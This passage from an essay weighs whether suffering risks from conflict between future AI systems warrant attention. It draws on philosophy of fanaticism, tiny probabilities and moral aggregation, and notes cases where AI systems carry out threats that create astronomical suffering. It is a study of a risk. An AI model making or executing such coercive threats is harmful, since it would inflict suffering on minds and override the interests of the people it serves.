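Kaczmarek offers a more useful test in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, which compares two long shots. In one, a shifty man offers to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic in return for your pocket change. In the other, a warlord offers that, if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days, he will release medicine that would save millions of children. Kaczmarek would refuse the first offer and accept the second, even if both had the same expected value. He proposes that we may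 ignore outlandish outcomes, meaning those that could happen only if a picture of the world that we hardly believe turned out to be true. Snow in Los Angeles is unlikely, but it doesn't depend on such a picture.

By this test, conflict between AI systems isn't outlandish. It requires computers, failed bargaining and energy from stars, all of which fit what we already believe about physics. The least certain ingredient is digital minds that can suffer, but many people who study consciousness take that possibility seriously. Kaczmarek's rule would still let us ignore a proponent who raised the stakes by imagining unlimited computing power.

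The probabilities in this dispute are also much higher than the mugger's. The one published range is 0.1% to 10%, and even if each of the six steps has a 20% chance, the combined probability is about one in 16,000. The chance that one person's work prevents the disaster is smaller, and individuals have to consider that too. If the risk is 1% and 50 people could together reduce it by a tenth, each person's share of the reduction is one in 50,000. If the risk is one in 16,000, each share is about one in eight million. People act on similarly small chances when they vote or buckle a seat belt for a short drive.

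### Fanaticism

A skeptic who thinks the probability is minute, say one in 10^21, can make the stronger objection that letting it guide our decisions is fanatical. Philosophers call a view fanatical if it lets a tiny probability of something huge enough outweigh anything certain. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines the negative form, which is the relevant one here, as the view that for any loss and any probability above zero, some greater loss is so bad that we should accept the first loss for certain to avoid that probability of the greater one.

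Most people find it absurd that a tiny chance of enormous suffering could be worse than the certainty of far less, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that this conclusion is hard to avoid. Their main example is about happy years, and they note that it also works for suffering. A 99.9% chance of ten years of suffering seems worse than one year for certain, and a 99.8% chance of 100 years seems worse still. Each further step multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 steps, we reach less than one chance in 10^21 of suffering for 10^50,000 years. If each step makes things worse, we should accept the certain year to avoid that last prospect.

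There are three possible responses. We can accept the conclusion, a position Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. We can take the timid view that, at some step, a tiny reduction in probability matters more than any increase in suffering. Or we can deny that the third prospect must be worse than the first if it is worse than the second and the second is worse than the first. The most natural reason for timidity is that badness has a limit, so beyond some point extra suffering hardly counts. Beckstead and Thomas are especially skeptical of this, because additional years of bad life don't seem to become less bad.

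*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that people who reject fanaticism face worse problems. If badness has a limit, the value of preventing future suffering depends on how close the world's total already is to that limit. We might then have to find out how much the ancient Egyptians suffered before deciding whether a gamble to prevent suffering next century is worth taking.

Wilkinson also distrusts our intuitions about small risks. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. One objection is that we live only once and can't repeat a gamble until it succeeds. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so as a group they can expect long shots to succeed eventually. That reply is weak for the conflict pathway, because the success of everyone who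 works on it depends on the same facts about superintelligent systems. If those facts make such conflict impossible, all their efforts will fail.

Russell isn't persuaded by the arguments for fanaticism. One of them, from Beckstead and Thomas, relies on the principle that adding the same distant events to two options never changes which is better. Russell tests this with a lottery W that creates two happy lives if a coin first lands heads on flip one, four on flip two, eight on flip three, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds, but each prize is one life smaller. W is therefore better than either, and by the principle two copies of W must be better than X and Y together. But Russell uses an extra coin to arrange X and Y so that together they always create as many lives as two copies of W, which contradicts this. Weaker versions of the principle still support fanaticism, and Russell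 doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values Are Huge* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel answers Beckstead and Thomas more bluntly. He argues that if formal decision theory gives bad results when the stakes are enormous, we can do without it, as people did for most of history. This is a reasonable attitude to a mugger, but it doesn't give us another method, and skeptics need one to argue that s-risks deserve less attention than extinction.

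None of these philosophers has settled the matter, but the dispute over AI conflict depends on it less than one might expect, because someone who gives the pathway a 1% chance can take it seriously without being a fanatic. Fanaticism becomes the only reason to worry when the chance is as small as one in 10^21.

### How much worse than extinction

Two people could agree on the expected suffering and still disagree about how much it matters compared with extinction. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this point in commenting on the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2019 research agenda. He expected AI systems to be amoral rather than cruel, so he saw few plausible routes to an s-risk. He considered conflict and executed threats the most plausible.

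Yet Shah thought focusing on the agenda made sense only under an ethical view that treats s-risks as far worse than extinction. If they are worse but not far worse, he expected other technical research to do more good. He thought an AI system that doesn't care about us was both more likely and easier to prevent by technical means.

His reasoning can be written as a condition. Let w be how many times worse an s-risk is than extinction, P_s and P_x the probabilities of the two, and r_s and r_x the share of each risk that a given amount of work would remove. Work on conflict does more good when

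w × P_s × r_s > P_x × r_x.

Suppose the probability of an executed threat on an astronomical scale is 0.1% and the probability of extinction is 10%, both invented figures. If the same amount of work would remove an equal share of either risk, work on threats prevents more expected harm only if an executed threat is more than 100 times as bad as extinction. If extinction risk is five times as tractable, the threat must be more than 500 times as bad.

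Much of w comes from how one weighs suffering against happiness. Suppose a civilization uses a millionth of its resources to carry out a threat and the rest to support happy lives, and every mind takes the same resources to run. If one suffering mind cancels out one happy mind, the threat hardly affects the total. If it cancels out a million, the threat cancels out nearly all the happiness in that civilization. At 300 million, the ratio one proponent would accept, the suffering outweighs the happiness by a factor of 300.

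The effect of executed threats on a future's value depends on how a moral view adds up good and bad, as well as on their ratio. Forethought considers what would happen if executed threats took up a small but meaningful share of future resources. Some moral views limit how much value good things can add. If such a view weighs good and bad together and gives bad things little extra weight, a mostly great future is still likely. If it adds them up separately, more good can't make up for the bad once the good has reached its limit. If the bad has an equal limit, a large civilization will probably reach both, and the total will be zero at best. If the bad has no limit, the future is probably worse than nothing.

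Most of the moral views Forethought considers are sensitive to executed threats, so it concludes that we should try hard to prevent these threats, even if we must give up other things of value. This is a good argument for people who are unsure which moral view is right. However, the "small but meaningful" share is an assumption, and skeptics argue that the share would be close to zero.

### The size of a risk and the chance of reducing it

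Enormous stakes are a reason to act only if the action makes disaster less likely. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* asked why refusing to pay the stranger should make the deaths more likely rather than less. The same question applies to research on AI conflict. Clifton warns that making commitments slightly more credible could make conflict worse. If a project has a 51% chance of reducing the risk by some amount and a 49% chance of increasing it by the same amount, its expected benefit is 2% of that of a project certain to reduce the risk by that amount.

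*Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* argues that s-risks are easier to reduce than the risk of misaligned AI. Alignment requires giving an AI one of a tiny fraction of all possible goals, whereas preventing s-risks only requires avoiding a few outlying disasters. Similarly, at a shooting range, it is much easier to avoid killing the people next to you than to hit the center of the target. There are also perhaps a tenth as many people working on s-risks from AI as on alignment, so each additional person might achieve more.

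But if AI systems would be as eager to avoid destructive conflict as the post expects, research makes a difference only where they would otherwise have failed to find a way to avoid it or had already ruled that way out.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks the stakes are high enough that making their use more likely is still worthwhile. If, hypothetically, systems would use them 95% of the time anyway and research raised this to 96%, the research would prevent a fifth of the cases where they don't.

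How hard that would be depends on why the failures happen. If early systems and their developers don't know about safe Pareto improvements, AI companies could reduce the risk with little effort by adding good material on them to training data. But the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that most of the risk might come from broad pressures to commit first, which it considers hard to influence reliably.
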